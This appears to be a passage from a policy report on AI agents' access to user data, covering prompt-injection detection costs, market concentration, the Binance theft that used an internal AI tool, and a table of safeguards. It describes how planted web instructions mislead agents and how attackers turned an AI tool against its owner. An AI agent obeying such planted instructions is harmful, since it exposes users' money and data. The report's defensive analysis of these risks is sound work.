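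Scanning pages for attacks causes false alarms and can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at spotting attacks in the Perplexity tests, wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. At that rate, an agent that read 200 harmless pages a day would raise about 28 false alarms. Leading models cost between $19 and $181 per 1,000 pages, while a small detector that the researchers trained cost $0.18 and made fewer mistakes. A start-up scanning 200 pages a day for each of 1,000 customers would pay about $1,100 a month for the small detector and at least $114,000 for a leading model.

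These studies all measure how easily agents can be misled, not how much money or data users have lost. The Perplexity collection shows that people do plant instructions on real websites, but it cannot show how common this is because it started from pages that software had already flagged.

### The risks of leaving data with a few firms

If outside agents cannot access the data, users who want an agent must rely on the firm that holds it. Google, for example, can hold one person's mail, payments, searches and location. Keeping data with one firm makes security simpler in some ways, because fewer companies store copies and the firm can repair a weakness for everyone at once, but a single failure can expose much more data.

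In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to the company's email service. They read mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. State Department staff discovered it, partly because the department paid for more detailed logs than ordinary customers had.

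Outsiders also have little evidence for judging a closed agent's security. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three AI developers published about prompt injection and found that only one reported results with and without safeguards. A customer choosing between built-in assistants could not compare the other two on this point.

The Open Markets Institute is more worried about corporate power than security breaches. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) presented the institute's November report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. He counted 29 Google and 18 Microsoft products around the companies' assistants, and many of these products share data with the assistant or steer users towards it.

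Colville expects a dominant agent to charge merchants high commissions and favour companies that pay. If the owner's agent bought printer paper for €44 from a supplier that paid commission when the same paper cost €40 elsewhere, the owner would overpay by €4 an order and probably never find out. A dominant agent could also make it easier to use personal data to set the price each buyer sees, a practice called surveillance pricing. Colville also fears that the company behind such an agent would influence which news people see and could threaten to cut them off from essential services.

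The harms are predictions, while the product counts describe today's market. Similar conduct in web search gives the predictions some support. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping comparison service above rivals' in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The Commission found that traffic to some competing sites had dropped suddenly, by 85% in Britain.

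*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) similarly predicts that the first successful agents will belong to platform companies and will increase surveillance and the fees platforms extract. It acknowledges that users may like the convenience of an agent from a company they already know.

Opening access would not guarantee a loyal agent, since a start-up can take commission too. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argued that the law should make agents work for their users or make clear when they work for a company. Such a rule would cover both built-in and outside agents. But open access makes it easier for customers to leave a disloyal agent, which is why Colville thinks the risks are lower in a competitive market.

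### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026 shows how an attacker can turn a company's own AI tool against it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, described the steps from Binance's incident report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that managed Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
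2. In September, the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, on behalf of an invented company. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets. They drained 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies.

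By 3 November, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Binance promised to cover customers' losses and had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Binance also rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

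Security executive Ori Segal considered the AI tool the only new element of the attack on Binance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. No rival had demanded access to Binance's systems, and no law had required Binance to open them. The tool was dangerous because it helped an attacker who controlled one engineer's computer reach two others.

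The theft shows that ownership is a poor guide to a tool's safety. What the tool can access and who must approve its actions matter more. The theft does not show that in-house tools are riskier than outside ones, because cryptocurrency exchanges attract unusually capable thieves and victims can rarely reverse a transfer.

### Comparing the safeguards

Firms and regulators can choose from several safeguards between full access and none. Accreditation approves the company that will receive the data, while certification tests its product. The burdens in the last column are judgements based mainly on experience in banking.

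| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains | Burden on a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tokens | Large losses after a theft or hijack | Misuse within the limits | Low, because the data holder does most of the work |
| Approval for risky actions | Payments and messages the user did not want | Users who approve without reading | Low cost, but a slower agent |
| Accreditation | Careless or dishonest developers | Break-ins after approval | High, and payable before the first sale |
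| Logs | Misuse that nobody notices | Losses before anyone looks | Low to moderate |
| Liability | Developers who save money on security | Losses larger than the firm can pay | High if the firm must buy insurance |
| Independent certification | Weak products and biased decisions by platforms | Attacks invented after the test | High, unless several platforms accept one certificate |

Narrow tokens offer the most protection for the least burden. If the owner's agent can pay only existing suppliers, up to €500 per payment and €5,000 a month, an attacker who misleads it cannot send money to a new account. The company might still pay a supplier twice, but it could usually get the money back. A payment limit does not stop the agent from leaking messages, so an agent that reads email from strangers also needs limits on where it can send information.

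Approval works best when the agent asks rarely. An owner who must approve all 200 of a company's monthly invoices will soon stop reading them. Limiting approval to new payees and unusually large amounts might reduce the requests to a dozen. The bank's app should send the request, because a misled agent could describe the payment falsely. The extra step can be short, like entering the code that phone companies send to prevent port-out fraud. But a platform that required three taps for a rival's agent and one for its own would gain an advantage.

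Accreditation and certification are hardest on newcomers because the costs are fixed. If a yearly assessment costs €60,000, a start-up with 2,000 customers would pay €30 for each, while a company with two million would pay 3 cents. Australia's demanding accreditation rules for bank data discouraged many firms from applying. Regulators could reduce the burden by basing tests on what an agent is allowed to do, with a lighter check for one that only reads invoices than for one that pays them. A start-up could also reuse a model supplier's test results and pay only for tests of its own software.

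Logs help once an attack has begun. The Drift thieves were active for at least ten days, long enough for an alert about unusual exports to limit the damage, but the Binance thieves took their first five wallets in four minutes. Dziemian and colleagues noted that agents' activity logs are too long and complex for users to inspect effectively, so software has to pick out the unusual entries. The data holder should keep its own copy of the logs, since an attacker who controls the agent may be able to alter the agent's records.

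Liability gives developers a reason to use the other safeguards, but a start-up with €200,000 in the bank cannot repay a €2 million loss. Insurance would cover the difference. Britain requires it for firms that connect to bank accounts, and an insurer might charge less for an agent whose access tokens have narrow permissions. A large platform can absorb the same loss, so strict liability could drive out small firms even if their agents were equally safe.

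Independent certification matters most where the firm that controls access also competes for users, as Google does under the EU's Android decision. An outside tester would need to repeat its tests as attacks change and publish results for the platform's own agent as well as its rivals'. If a rival's agent did better than the platform's own, the platform would then have to give a reason other than security for excluding it.
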